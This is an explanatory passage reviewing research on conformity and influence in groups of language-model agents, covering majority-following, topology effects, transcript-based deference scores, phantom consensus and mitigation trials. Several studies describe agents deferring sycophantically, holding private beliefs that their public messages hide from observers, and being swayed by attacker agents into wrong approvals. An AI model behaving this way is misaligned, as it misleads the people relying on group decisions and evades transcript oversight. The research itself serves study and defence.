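De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, a study of mass agreement published in *Science Advances* in 2026, made the news that August under headlines such as Öz's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (2026). An earlier version, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), describes the method in detail.

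Half of the agents start with one meaningless option, such as "k", and half with another, such as "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of all the others, described as its friends, with the option each supports, and states which option it wants to support. It has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt doesn't ask for agreement. De Marzo and colleagues found that in nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing an option followed one curve:

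P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where m is again the lead of that option over the other. The number β, which they call the majority force, differs between models. If 60% of the others support an option, an agent with a β of 0.5 picks it 55% of the time, and one with a β of 3.75 picks it 82% of the time. Like the assertion strength in the naming game of Minegishi and colleagues, it describes how far an agent exaggerates the majority it sees.

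A group can drift towards agreement once β exceeds 1, but it reaches full agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents. In most models, β also falls as the list gets longer. Together, these effects limit the size of group that can fully agree in a reasonable time to about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. All four models are old, and the measured time to agreement for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

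The university's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, warns that groups of agents can make wrong decisions in complete agreement. That may well be true, but in this experiment neither "k" nor "z" was a wrong choice. The agents lost nothing by following the majority, and the list gave them little else to base a choice on.

### What group size changes

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked which option a population settles on. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words, gaining points if they match and losing points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and knows nothing about the rest of the population. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, so they could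 simulate thousands of agents without running the model each time.

The population often settled on something other than what its members preferred at the start. Discussion strengthened an existing preference in some cases and created one among neutral agents in others, and it could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". This can happen because the starting preference is that of an agent with an empty memory, and a model with a mixed history in its prompt can lean the other way.

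Larger populations were more predictable. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. A chance early streak can lead a small group to settle on either word, but chance averages out in a large group, so the model's systematic bias determines the outcome. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a developer who has tested a group of ten cannot assume that a group of 1,000 will behave the same way.

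De Marzo and colleagues found that larger groups agree less easily, and Flint and colleagues found that larger populations make the outcome more certain. The results are compatible because De Marzo's agents had to read a list that grew with the group, while Flint's met one partner at a time regardless of population size. Flint's agents also earned points for matching, which gave them a good reason to conform.

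### Does it matter who talks to whom?

In all these populations, any agent could influence any other. Developers can also restrict whose messages each agent reads, and two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether that matters.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents check 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined. The agents sat in a ring and read between two and six neighbours. Each gave a verdict y (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence p, and a formula then set its official position:

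score = [α p_i y_i + (1 − α) Σ p_j y_j] / [α p_i + (1 − α) Σ p_j],

where the sums run over its neighbours and a score of at least 0.5 counts as "false". The researchers chose α, the agent's reliance on itself.

With GPT-4o and an α of 0.75, going from two neighbours to six cut the time to consensus from 5.1 rounds to 3.4 and raised accuracy from 79% to 85%. The accuracy gain may be chance, since the standard errors were as large as 9 points. Han and colleagues also report that agents held more wrong verdicts with high confidence when they had more neighbours and relied less on themselves. In a star-shaped network, where one agent reads the rest and decides, accuracy depended mainly on the model in the centre, a kind of dominance that the developer builds in.

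Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how agents change their opinions instead of assuming a rule. In 73,080 exchanges, eight small models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, estimated the probability that a claim was true, read one peer's estimate and answered again. Dhayalkar then used the measured responses to simulate 10,000 agents for 30 rounds on networks of different shapes and densities. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average opinion.

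The outcome depended on each model's own drift. Qwen2.5-0.5B raised its estimate by about the same amount after discussing a false claim as after discussing a true one, so it was agreeing rather than responding to evidence. Such shifts add up over many rounds, and simulated populations of four of the eight models usually ended up believing false claims. Results were similar in groups of 12 real agents, where changing the network moved their final belief in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

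Drift also reduces the influence of stubborn agents. If agents moved halfway to one random neighbour in each round, as in the DeGroot example, a stubborn tenth of the population would draw the rest about 79% of the way to its opinion in 30 rounds. In Dhayalkar's simulations, when a tenth of the agents held firmly to the truth, they shifted the final average by at most 0.15, and their main effect was to prevent agreement.

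The difference in design explains most of the disagreement. Han's formula adds up the neighbours' weights, so an agent with more neighbours gives its own verdict a smaller share of the total. With equal confidence and an α of 0.75, its own verdict has 60% of the weight against two neighbours but only 33% against six, so six neighbours who agree with each other can overrule it, while two cannot. Dhayalkar's agents read a single neighbour per round in every network, so a denser network gave them more possible partners without increasing the pressure on them.

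The two studies also measured different outcomes. Han's clearest effect is on how fast agents agree, while Dhayalkar's main result is about what they agree on. Even the classical theory that Dhayalkar set out to refute predicts that connections determine how fast agents agree but, if influence is balanced, don't change the final average. Yang's results with newer models fit this reading. After four rounds, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups were still about 35 points apart when each agent read two neighbours, and about 8 points apart when each read four. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed far apart in every network. Since most real discussions stop after a few rounds, a network that only slows agreement can still determine whether a dissenting answer remains at the final vote.

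### From arbitrary choices to right answers

An agent that chooses between two meaningless letters has no reason to resist the majority, so such experiments probably show conformity near its strongest. When De Marzo and colleagues named the options "yes" and "no" instead, the models preferred "yes" so strongly that they did not always switch to "no" even when every other agent had chosen it. Knowing the right answer could also weaken conformity, as it seems to have done in Yang's groups that returned to 71% water. The limit of 80 agents for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how many GPT-4o agents would agree on a medical diagnosis.

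The threshold is more likely to carry over. A lean towards the right answer enters Okawa's equation in the same place as a bias, and conformity amplifies both. Agents that are each slightly more likely to be right than wrong can become almost unanimously right. El and colleagues fitted a related equation to more than 10,000 groups and found conformity strong enough for opinions to harden through interaction. Their groups became more accurate on mathematics problems. If most agents lean towards the same mistake on a question, the equation predicts an equally unanimous wrong answer.

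## Measuring deference and dominance from the transcript

A developer deciding whether to trust a unanimous group often has only the transcript of answers and messages from each round. Computing the disagreement collapse rate requires questions with known answers, and tracing influence through attention requires the model's weights. Neither method works if the agents have agreed on a housing plan, which has no known answer, and their model runs on another company's servers.

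In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose scores computed only from the agents' stated positions and a rating of their reasoning. They start from theories of democratic deliberation, in which participants should change their minds in response to one another's arguments and no one participant should control the result. For each requirement, they worked out what a violation would look like in a transcript and wrote a formula to detect it. The scores suit discussions in which every agent represents a different perspective and should have an equal say. Pitre and colleagues accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent may know the answer.

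### The formulas

In round t, agent a states a position x_a(t) on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A judge model reads the question, the earlier turns and the agent's message, and rates from 0 to 1 how well the message justifies the position. This rating, q_a(t), is a weight in the scores.

Engagement is the average change of position, weighted by the quality of the reasoning:

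engagement = Σ q_a(t) |x_a(t) − x_a(t − 1)| / (A(T − 1)).

Here A is the number of agents, T is the number of rounds, and the sum runs over all agents and all rounds after the first. Agents score low if they repeat themselves or change position without a good reason.

Responsiveness is the share of changes that bring an agent closer to the rest of the group, again with more weight on well-argued changes. A change counts if

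|x_a(t) − m_a(t − 1)| < |x_a(t − 1) − m_a(t − 1)|,

where m_a(t − 1) is the other agents' average position in the previous round.

For influence asymmetry, agent a gains influence whenever another agent b moves closer to the position that a held in the previous round:

I_a = Σ q_b(t), summed over every b and t for which |x_b(t) − x_a(t − 1)| < |x_b(t − 1) − x_a(t − 1)|.

Dividing each agent's influence by the total gives its share p_a, and

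asymmetry = 1 − H / log A, with H = −Σ p_a log p_a.

H is the entropy of the influence shares. If all agents have the same influence, H equals log A and the asymmetry is 0. If one agent has all the influence, H is 0 and the asymmetry is 1.

Balance describes how the group converged. Let C_total be the fall in the standard deviation of the positions over the whole discussion, C_max the largest fall in a single round, and V the number of times the standard deviation switched between falling and rising. Then

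balance = (1 − C_max / C_total)(1 − V / (T − 2)).

A tiny constant added to C_total prevents division by zero. A group that agrees all at once scores 0, while one that converges in equal steps scores (T − 2)/(T − 1), which is 0.5 for three rounds and 0.75 for five.

Multiple-choice answers have no distances between them, so Pitre and colleagues count switches instead. A switch is responsive if more of the other agents support the new answer than the old one, and the agents that already held the new answer get credit for the influence.

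Two further scores describe the outcome. Stability is the share of agents that could not become more satisfied by changing their final position while the others kept theirs. Welfare is the average change in the agents' satisfaction from the start of the discussion to the end. For multiple-choice questions, agreement with peers replaces satisfaction in both scores, so every unanimous group has perfect stability, even if its members copied each other.

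### Two unanimous groups

Suppose two groups of three agents discuss whether a city should ban building on its coast, and the judge gives every message a weight of 1. In one group, agent 1 never changes its position and the others adopt it (the takeover). In the other, two agents start at opposite extremes and both move to the middle (the compromise).

| | Takeover | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, rounds 1 to 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |
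| Agent 2, rounds 1 to 3 | −1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Agent 3, rounds 1 to 3 | −2, 0, 2 | −2, −1, 0 |
| Engagement | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Responsive changes | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Influence of agents 1, 2 and 3 | 4, 0, 0 | 2, 4, 2 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 | 0.05 |
| Balance | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In the takeover, agents 2 and 3 each move towards agent 1 twice, which gives agent 1 an influence of 4. Agent 2 gains no influence from agent 3's moves, because when agent 3 goes from −2 to 0, it passes agent 2's earlier position of −1 and ends up just as far from it on the other side. The same happens in the next round. Agent 1 has all the influence, so the asymmetry is 1.

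In the compromise, agents 1 and 3 each move towards agent 2 twice and towards each other twice. The shares of influence are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so H is 1.04. Since log 3 is 1.10, the asymmetry is about 0.05.

Both groups are unanimous after three rounds and have almost the same balance, so only the asymmetry clearly distinguishes them. But with every weight at 1, the numbers would be the same if agent 1 were the only one that had read a report on coastal flooding and had explained it well.

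In the compromise, agent 2 never moved and gets the highest influence score, even though it may have said nothing useful. Agents 1 and 3 may have responded only to each other and met at agent 2's position because it was halfway between them. The formula measures who came closer to whom, which is weak evidence of who caused the change.

### How well the scores perform

Pitre and colleagues tested the scores on debates between agents using GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind today's best models. In debates on city planning, the agents took their views from interviews with people in Miami's companies, charities, public agencies and universities. In debates on politics, they played US senators and other partisans. In a third set, they debated 100 MMLU-Pro questions in roles such as sceptic or verifier. Each debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds.

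The researchers instructed GPT-4o agents in the political debates to misbehave in six ways, to check that each score reacts to the right fault. The table shows how much of its normal value each score lost, as a share. Inverse asymmetry is high when the agents share influence evenly.

| Instructed fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Inverse asymmetry | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents never change position | 81% | 18% | 5% | 22% |
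| Agents ignore each other | 21% | 79% | 7% | 19% |
| Agents agree without evidence | 64% | 31% | 42% | 38% |
| One agent acts as a dictator | 26% | 34% | 83% | 29% |
| Agents flip back and forth | 58% | 52% | 11% | 55% |
| Agents converge early | 33% | 27% | 24% | 76% |

The dictator shows up clearly in the inverse asymmetry score, but no single score identifies sycophancy (agreement without evidence). Sycophancy lowered engagement more than it lowered any other score, by 64%, but agents that never changed position lowered engagement even more, and their fault is nearly the opposite. A combination of scores might work better, because sycophancy also lowered inverse asymmetry much more than stubbornness or flipping did. Pitre and colleagues did not test whether an observer could recognise sycophancy from such a combination. Agents instructed to agree without evidence are probably also easier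 to spot than agents that defer by habit.

The researchers then compared the scores with human preferences and with correct answers. For each subject, three people read each of 60 pairs of debates and chose the better deliberation. The ranges below cover the three models and a mixed group. Choosing at random would agree with people 50% of the time.

| Signal | Matches people's choice, city planning | Matches people's choice, politics | Correlation with right answers, MMLU-Pro |
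|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 53–57% | 51–55% | 0.17–0.20 |
| Judge model's overall rating | 58–63% | 56–60% | 0.35–0.39 |
| Engagement | 61–68% | 63–67% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 69–73% | 67–71% | 0.47–0.52 |
| Balance | 66–73% | 64–71% | 0.46–0.50 |
| Inverse asymmetry | 70–76% | 65–70% | 0.50–0.55 |
| All four together | 72–75% | 70–74% | 0.52–0.57 |

Consensus predicted which debate people preferred barely better than chance. The four scores together did much better, but the instructions favoured them, because readers were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are close to what the formulas measure. With 60 pairs, a result near 75% has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so the ranking of the individual scores is uncertain.

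The correlation with right answers is better evidence, because nobody built it into the test. When the first majority was wrong, 74% of debates with high scores ended on the right answer, compared with 40% of debates with low scores. Pitre and colleagues do not report how many debates these percentages cover. Some of the gap also follows from the definitions, since a group with a wrong majority can hardly recover unless agents change their answers, and a group in which nobody changes has no engagement. The judge may also have recognised right answers and rated the arguments for them more highly. Recomputing the scores with every weight set to 1 would show how much of the gap comes from the judge's ratings.

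Accuracy rose as the scores went from low to moderate, but for several scores it flattened or fell at high values. A developer who tuned a group to maximise these scores could therefore make its answers less accurate.

### Deference that earns a good score

Responsiveness rises when agents move towards the group, which is also what sycophantic agents do. Suppose four agents hold position 2, and a fifth moves from −2 to 2 because it is outnumbered. Its change counts as responsive, and the asymmetry is only 0.14 because the other four share the influence equally. With multiple-choice answers, a responsive change is by definition a switch to a more popular answer, which is close to what experiments with scripted peers count as conformity.

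Detecting sycophancy therefore depends mostly on the judge's rating. The judge can detect it when an agent writes only "I agree with the others", but may miss it when an agent defers and then writes a sound argument for its new position. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, agents often settled on a new answer before writing any reasons. Yao and colleagues' sycophancy score has the same problem, since it also comes from a model that reads the exchange. Pitre and colleagues do not report how well their judge's ratings match those of human readers.

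Another problem is that the influence formula weights each move by the quality of the follower's reasoning, so blind deference adds the least to a leader's measured influence. Three unexplained moves towards a dominant agent, at a weight of 0.1 each, give that agent an influence of 0.3. One well-argued move towards another agent, at a weight of 0.9, gives three times as much. If all the followers reason equally badly, the weights cancel out and the asymmetry stays the same. With weights of 0.2 in the takeover, engagement would fall from 1.17 to 0.23 while the asymmetry remained at 1.

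When agents rarely move, a discussion can look dominated by one of them purely by chance. If one of three agents takes a single step towards one peer and away from the other, that is enough for an asymmetry of 1. This may partly explain why inverse asymmetry in the political debates rose from 0.66 with three agents to 0.84 with seven. Pitre and colleagues conclude that larger groups share influence more evenly, but small groups also make fewer moves, and a few moves are rarely spread evenly. High balance can also be misleading, because a group in which nobody ever moves gets the top score of 1.

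### Agreeable words

The formulas do have the advantage of using declared positions instead of the tone of the messages. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* shows why that matters. Committees of two or three newer models (drawn from three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) debated 50 opinion questions, and the researchers told each member to be friendly, neutral or hostile in a given turn. Members reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71–96% of friendly replies and 10–19% of hostile ones.

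In 92–97% of comparisons, a member's last answer was the same as its first. Counting expressions of agreement in the transcript would mostly have measured the effect of the instructions about tone. The stable answers are weak evidence of independence, though, because members with no instruction about tone already agreed strongly with most messages they read, and so had little reason to change.

In this study, an outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also rated how far each reply agreed with the message before it. A second model matched its ratings on 44 of 50 sampled replies, and a human reader matched them on 43. Rating agreement is easier than rating whether an agent had a good reason to agree, so these figures don't apply to the judge that Pitre and colleagues used.

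Declared positions can also hide a partial change. The researchers asked Qwen3.8-27B to rate its earlier statement after reading either a peer's objection or neutral filler. When both members had been leaning towards disagreement, the objection lowered its most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, a change that a five-position scale would not record. The probability of its chosen answer stayed close to 100%.

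### Phantom consensus

An agent's public position may also differ from what it would decide alone. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) compare agents' public decisions with the decisions those agents made in isolation and with each agent's estimate of what the others privately believed. They define a phantom consensus as public agreement that the agents' private decisions do not support.

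They wrote 480 scenarios about matters such as hiring, content moderation and financial compliance. In each one, an agent must approve a case, block it or send it for review. One option is right and another is the phantom target, a plausible mistake. In one example, a bank's client wants to move $5 million through several new anonymous wallets and gives only a vague explanation. The right option is to send the case for review, and the phantom target is to approve it.

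Four agents, all copies of one model, decide each case under five conditions. In the first, each agent sees only the case. In the main condition, it also reads comments that the prompt attributes to the other agents. The comments hint at the phantom target without recommending it, for example by noting that the client has submitted all the paperwork. The agent then makes its decision and estimates the others' private view. One control condition replaces the hints with neutral comments, and another replaces them with a statement that a majority supports the phantom target. In the last condition, the agent sees the hints and the other three agents' recorded private decisions.

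| Right decisions | Alone | Hints | Neutral comments | Stated majority | Private decisions revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | 61.2% | 75.2% | 65.5% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 66.0% | 74.9% | 66.3% | 78.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1% | 57.9% | 81.1% | 63.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.1% | 42.1% | 77.1% | 49.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 59.8% | 57.2% | 34.6% | 56.1% |
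| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 29.2% | 72.8% | 26.1% | 77.1% |

Hints lowered accuracy in all nine models tested, by 13 to 48 points. Sheshanarayana and colleagues also counted the scenarios in which at least three of the four agents were right alone and at most one was still right after the hints. These made up 9.8% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.3% with Qwen2.5-7B. Neutral comments barely lowered most models' accuracy, so the content of the hints mattered. But they lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy slightly more than the hints did.

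The agents were also poor at estimating the group's private view. Depending on the model, 56–77% of their estimates differed from what most of the others had decided alone. In one content moderation case, all four Qwen2.5-32B agents had privately chosen review. After the hints, all four approved the content and estimated that the group privately wanted approval.

The overall figures don't fit well with the idea that agents follow a consensus they have imagined. Gemini 3.5 Flash believed that the group favoured the phantom target in 65.8% of cases but chose that option itself in only 19.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, which made the most mistakes, chose it in 59.4% of cases but attributed it to the group in only 43.8%, so it often chose the phantom target without believing that the others wanted it. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their averages whether wrong estimates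 caused wrong decisions.

The comments also had no connection to the private decisions, because the researchers wrote them in advance and the agents whose decisions were recorded never made them. An agent that concluded from the hints that its peers leaned towards approval had understood the text as the researchers intended. Its estimate counts as an error only because the comments didn't reflect the peers' real decisions. In a live group, an agent's comments would presumably reflect its own decision, so such estimates should be more accurate.

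The hints also contain considerations about the case, so they can persuade. The three Gemini models gave the phantom target 2 to 4 points more often with the hints than with the statement about a majority, which suggests that conformity was not the only cause. The experiment also gave agents no audience, and the only indication in the prompt that others would see an agent's choice was the label "public decision" on the answer line.

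In most models, nearly all the agents that had been right alone and wrong after the hints returned to the right decision once they saw the recorded private decisions. The share ranged from 62% for Llama-3.1-8B to 100% for Mistral-Small-24B. Simple conformity could also produce this recovery, since most of the private decisions were right. The experiment does firmly establish that the same slanted comments can lead four agents to a decision that most of them would have rejected alone, as happened in Hu and Qu's safety panels. Detecting this effect requires comparing the group's decision with those the agents made in isolation.

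### Private answers during a live discussion

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, asked agents for private answers during a discussion. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. Zero, one or three of them were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked every ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the others never saw. They tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-120B.

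Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents privately held the false answer at the end. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%, so a reader of the chat would have seen less than half of the change. When an agent privately held the false answer, its message most often ignored the claim (37%) or hedged (21%), and sometimes rejected it (7%).

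In a group of ten agents, the one attacker wrote a tenth of the messages, so counting messages would not have revealed its influence. Being in a group also gave the nine ordinary agents little protection. They ended with the false answer 39.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% on the same questions when one ordinary agent faced one attacker, and the difference could be due to chance.

The private question called for an answer based on the agent's knowledge and the discussion, which could lead the agent to repeat what it had read. The false answers persisted when Huang and colleagues asked for the agent's own view instead. But a private answer is still a response to the same conversation, and different wording might change it.

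Other experiments find the reverse mismatch, in which agents sound more agreeable than their private views. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 64–94% of agents that privately opposed a proposal made neutral or supportive public statements, depending on which of eight models they ran on. The researchers had assigned the private views, so these agents did not give up a judgement of their own. The researchers classified the statements by counting keywords such as "harmful" or "reasonable", which matched human judgement in 82% of 100 scenarios. Counting neutral statements as conformity also raises the rate, whereas Huang and colleagues would not count a hedged statement as an endorsement.

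Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, turn the gap between public and private answers into a prediction about the group. Three rates matter. The withholding rate c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate a is how often it then holds that answer in private as well. The net correction rate γ is how much more often visible dissent moves agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong. If nearly everyone is wrong, the number of agents that are privately right changes in each round by a factor of

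1 − ca + (1 − c)γ.

The right answer can spread only if this factor is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). For example, if γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, the group can recover only if agents withhold their dissent less than 40% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden profile tasks. The further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold, the less discussion helped. They also controlled the withholding rate directly in four models. Discussion brought almost no gain when agents always stated the majority's answer. When they never did, the gain rose only in GPT-4o mini, whose public and private answers had differed. In the other three models, public and private answers already matched, so there was no hidden dissent to bring out.

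The names of the rates imply a cause that the measurements don't establish. An agent counts as withholding if it disagreed with the majority in the previous round and states the majority's answer in this one. It counts as internalising if its private answer has changed too. An agent that read a good argument and changed its mind would meet both conditions, so a high internalisation rate could reflect either deep deference or quick learning. Of the three rates, only the net correction rate depends on who was right.

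### What the discussion caused

Agents' positions can converge even if they never read each other's messages. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents different roles and opinions and had them discuss four contested topics for ten rounds, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each group had a matching run in which the same agents, starting from the same first messages, saw only their own earlier replies. The variance in the isolated agents' opinions fell by 44% on average. The groups ended with less variance than their isolated counterparts in 98 of 108 runs, so discussion added to the convergence. But anyone who had only the groups' transcripts would have attributed all of the convergence to the agents' influence on each other.

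A transcript score should therefore come with a comparison of this kind, like the controls without peers in studies of debate. The influence formula of Pitre and colleagues especially needs one, because if an agent drifts towards the middle on its own, every peer that already holds a middle position gets a higher influence score.

*When Order Matters* (2026) avoids part of the problem by measuring influence against the answers each side gave before the debate. It includes only questions on which a stronger and a weaker side disagreed when alone and the final majority chose one of their answers. These make up about 45% of the total. A side's influence is the share of these questions on which its answer won, so an agent gets no credit when others merely drift past its position. The measure still can't distinguish a side that argued well from one whose opponent gave in, and a right answer can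 win because the other side found its own mistake.

To establish that a particular message changed an answer, a researcher has to intervene, for example by varying the neighbour's opinion, as in Yang's coupling gain. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) tests single messages by holding the question and the preceding conversation fixed and measuring how a message changes the probability the receiver gives each possible answer. It then checks whether the message corrected the receiver or reinforced an error the agents shared. The method needs access to the model and its probabilities, which a transcript does not provide. To separate persuasion from deference, the researcher would also have to rerun the message without its reasons, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* did with whole groups.

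## Trials of remedies

Trying a remedy tests an explanation of why agents abandon right answers. If they do it because they prefer to agree, telling them to stand firm should help. If they do it because they have no better evidence than their peers' answers, the same instruction should only make them stubborn. Simple instructions have worked poorly so far. A reward for right answers did not reduce harmful switches in the debates of Wynn and colleagues, and the evidence that Yao and colleagues' mix of "peacemakers" and "troublemakers" helps is weak.

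### Telling agents to stand firm

A conformity rate counts only the right answers an agent gives up. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo also measure what the agent gains from its peers. Resistance is how often an agent keeps a right answer when its peers all give the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often an agent that was wrong alone switches to the right answer when its peers all give it. An agent that ignores its peers has perfect resistance but no receptivity.

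They tested 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, released between 2023 and 2026, with four scripted peers. The table gives average rates for six remedies on two of their three question sets and omits SimpleQA, which asks for facts without offering options.

| Remedy | MMLU: resistance | MMLU: receptivity | GPQA: resistance | GPQA: receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 59.6% | 41.1% | 70.0% |
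| One peer gives a different wrong answer | 76.4% | 55.9% | 40.3% | 66.3% |
| Focus only on the question | 80.0% | 53.8% | 44.9% | 64.6% |
| Act as a confident, independent expert | 79.4% | 50.1% | 49.1% | 59.2% |
| Reconsider the question on its merits | 82.8% | 44.3% | 49.4% | 54.0% |
| Change only for a specific reason | 79.8% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 58.8% |
| Reason step by step before answering | 77.5% | 61.8% | 45.8% | 60.0% |

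All the remedies except step-by-step reasoning required an immediate answer. On MMLU, each immediate-answer remedy raised resistance and lowered receptivity. A plot of the two rates against each other falls close to a straight downward line, which Hussain and Nielbo call the resistance-receptivity frontier (R² is 0.80 to 0.90, depending on the question set). The line is based on only six points, but the slope was also negative within 22 of the 23 models on MMLU and within all 23 on the other two question sets.

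The instructions did not make the models better at judging when to hold firm, as the sum of resistance and receptivity shows. An agent that followed its peers 40% of the time, whether its own answer was right or wrong, would have a resistance of 60% and a receptivity of 40%, for a total of 100%. Without a remedy, the models' total on MMLU was 134.5%, so they gave way more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The instruction to reconsider raised resistance most but lowered the total to 127.1%.

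This fits the view that agents defer for lack of evidence. Four peers write the same kind of message whether they are right or wrong, so an instruction can only change how much weight the agent gives that message. Anthropic described a similar choice between trusting too much and too little. Even the instruction that Hussain and Nielbo wrote to improve both rates, which told the agent to change its answer only for a specific reason, lowered receptivity by 10.7 points while raising resistance by 4.9. But the scripted peers gave no reasons that the agent could examine, so this instruction might do better in a live discussion.

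A peer with the right answer clearly reduced conformity, as Kumarappan and Mujoo also found, but a peer with a different wrong answer barely reduced it.

Whether extra resistance is worth its price depends on how often the peers are right. Suppose that in 100 cases, a right agent faces wrong peers 20 times and a wrong agent faces right peers 30 times, and that in the other 50 the peers make no difference. If a remedy raises resistance by r and lowers receptivity by c, the number of right answers changes by

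20r − 30c.

The gain in resistance must therefore be more than 1.5 times the loss in receptivity. On the MMLU figures, the instruction to reconsider gains 20 × 0.079, or about 1.6 right answers, and loses 30 × 0.153, or about 4.6, so the agent ends up with about three fewer. The gain would offset the loss only if the agent faced wrong peers about twice as often as right ones.

In an ordinary group, a lone dissenter is unlikely to be right. If five agents answer two-option questions independently and each is right 70% of the time, a lone dissenter is wrong about 13 times as often as right. Shared errors narrow this ratio, and several attackers could reverse it. The calculation also leaves out the value of disagreement as a warning, which the group loses whenever a lone dissenter gives in.

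Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, though neither increase was statistically significant across all subjects. In the 20 subjects where an agent can work out the answer, such as mathematics and formal logic, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Gains of that size would add about four right answers in the example above. Reasoning changed little in the 37 subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing the results, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

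On GPQA, reasoning made the models less receptive, as the other remedies did. On their own, the models answered only 36.9% of the questions correctly, so much of their reasoning was probably wrong. Reasoning seems to help by giving an agent its own evidence, which works only if the agent can reason to the right answer. Stronger models might therefore benefit from reasoning on harder questions.

These remedies all target deference, but the same experiment also bears on dominance. The models gave up fewer right answers when all four wrong peers declared themselves absolutely certain than when the peers made plain statements (18.6% against 22.8% on MMLU, and 58.3% against 71.0% on SimpleQA). This result doesn't support removing confident language from messages as a way to limit an agent's influence. However, four peers making the same emphatic claim may have looked suspicious, so one confident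 agent among hesitant ones could still have more influence.

### Detecting echoes and rewriting the question

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, start from a different explanation. They found that agents copied each other's answers, but also that many failed debates went wrong because the agents had misunderstood an unclear question. Their system interrupts a debate when most of the agents do any of the following:

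- keep the same answers from one round to the next without reaching agreement
- swap answers with each other
- adopt another agent's previous answer with a very similar explanation (a similarity score above 0.8).

The checks for copying and swapping interrupted 15–40% of debates, and the check for stalling interrupted 3–7%. The copying check detects repetition rather than deference itself, so an agent that understands a good argument and repeats it also triggers the check.

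After an interruption, a version of GPT-4o trained to rewrite questions rewords the question, and the agents continue with the new version. To train this rewriter, Pitre and colleagues gave GPT-4o the original questions, the agents' debates and the right answers. GPT-4o wrote three new versions of each question, and the researchers kept the one that most often led three test models to the right answer. In use, the rewriter is given only the original question. Its versions average about 100 words, compared with 30 for the originals.

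The table shows accuracy on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. The single agent had five worked examples in its prompt. The mixed group ran on Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o.

| Accuracy | One GPT-4o agent | Three GPT agents, debate with judge | Three GPT agents, CONSENSAGENT | Mixed group, no rewriting | Mixed group, CONSENSAGENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITAB (finding books) | 62% | 60% | 74% | 63% | 80% |
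| CLUTRR (family relations) | 50% | 40% | 52% | 42% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 63% | 51% | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| Ethics (moral dilemmas) | 71% | 77% | 78% | 70% | 78% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 94% | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59% | 60% | 55% | 43% | 77% |

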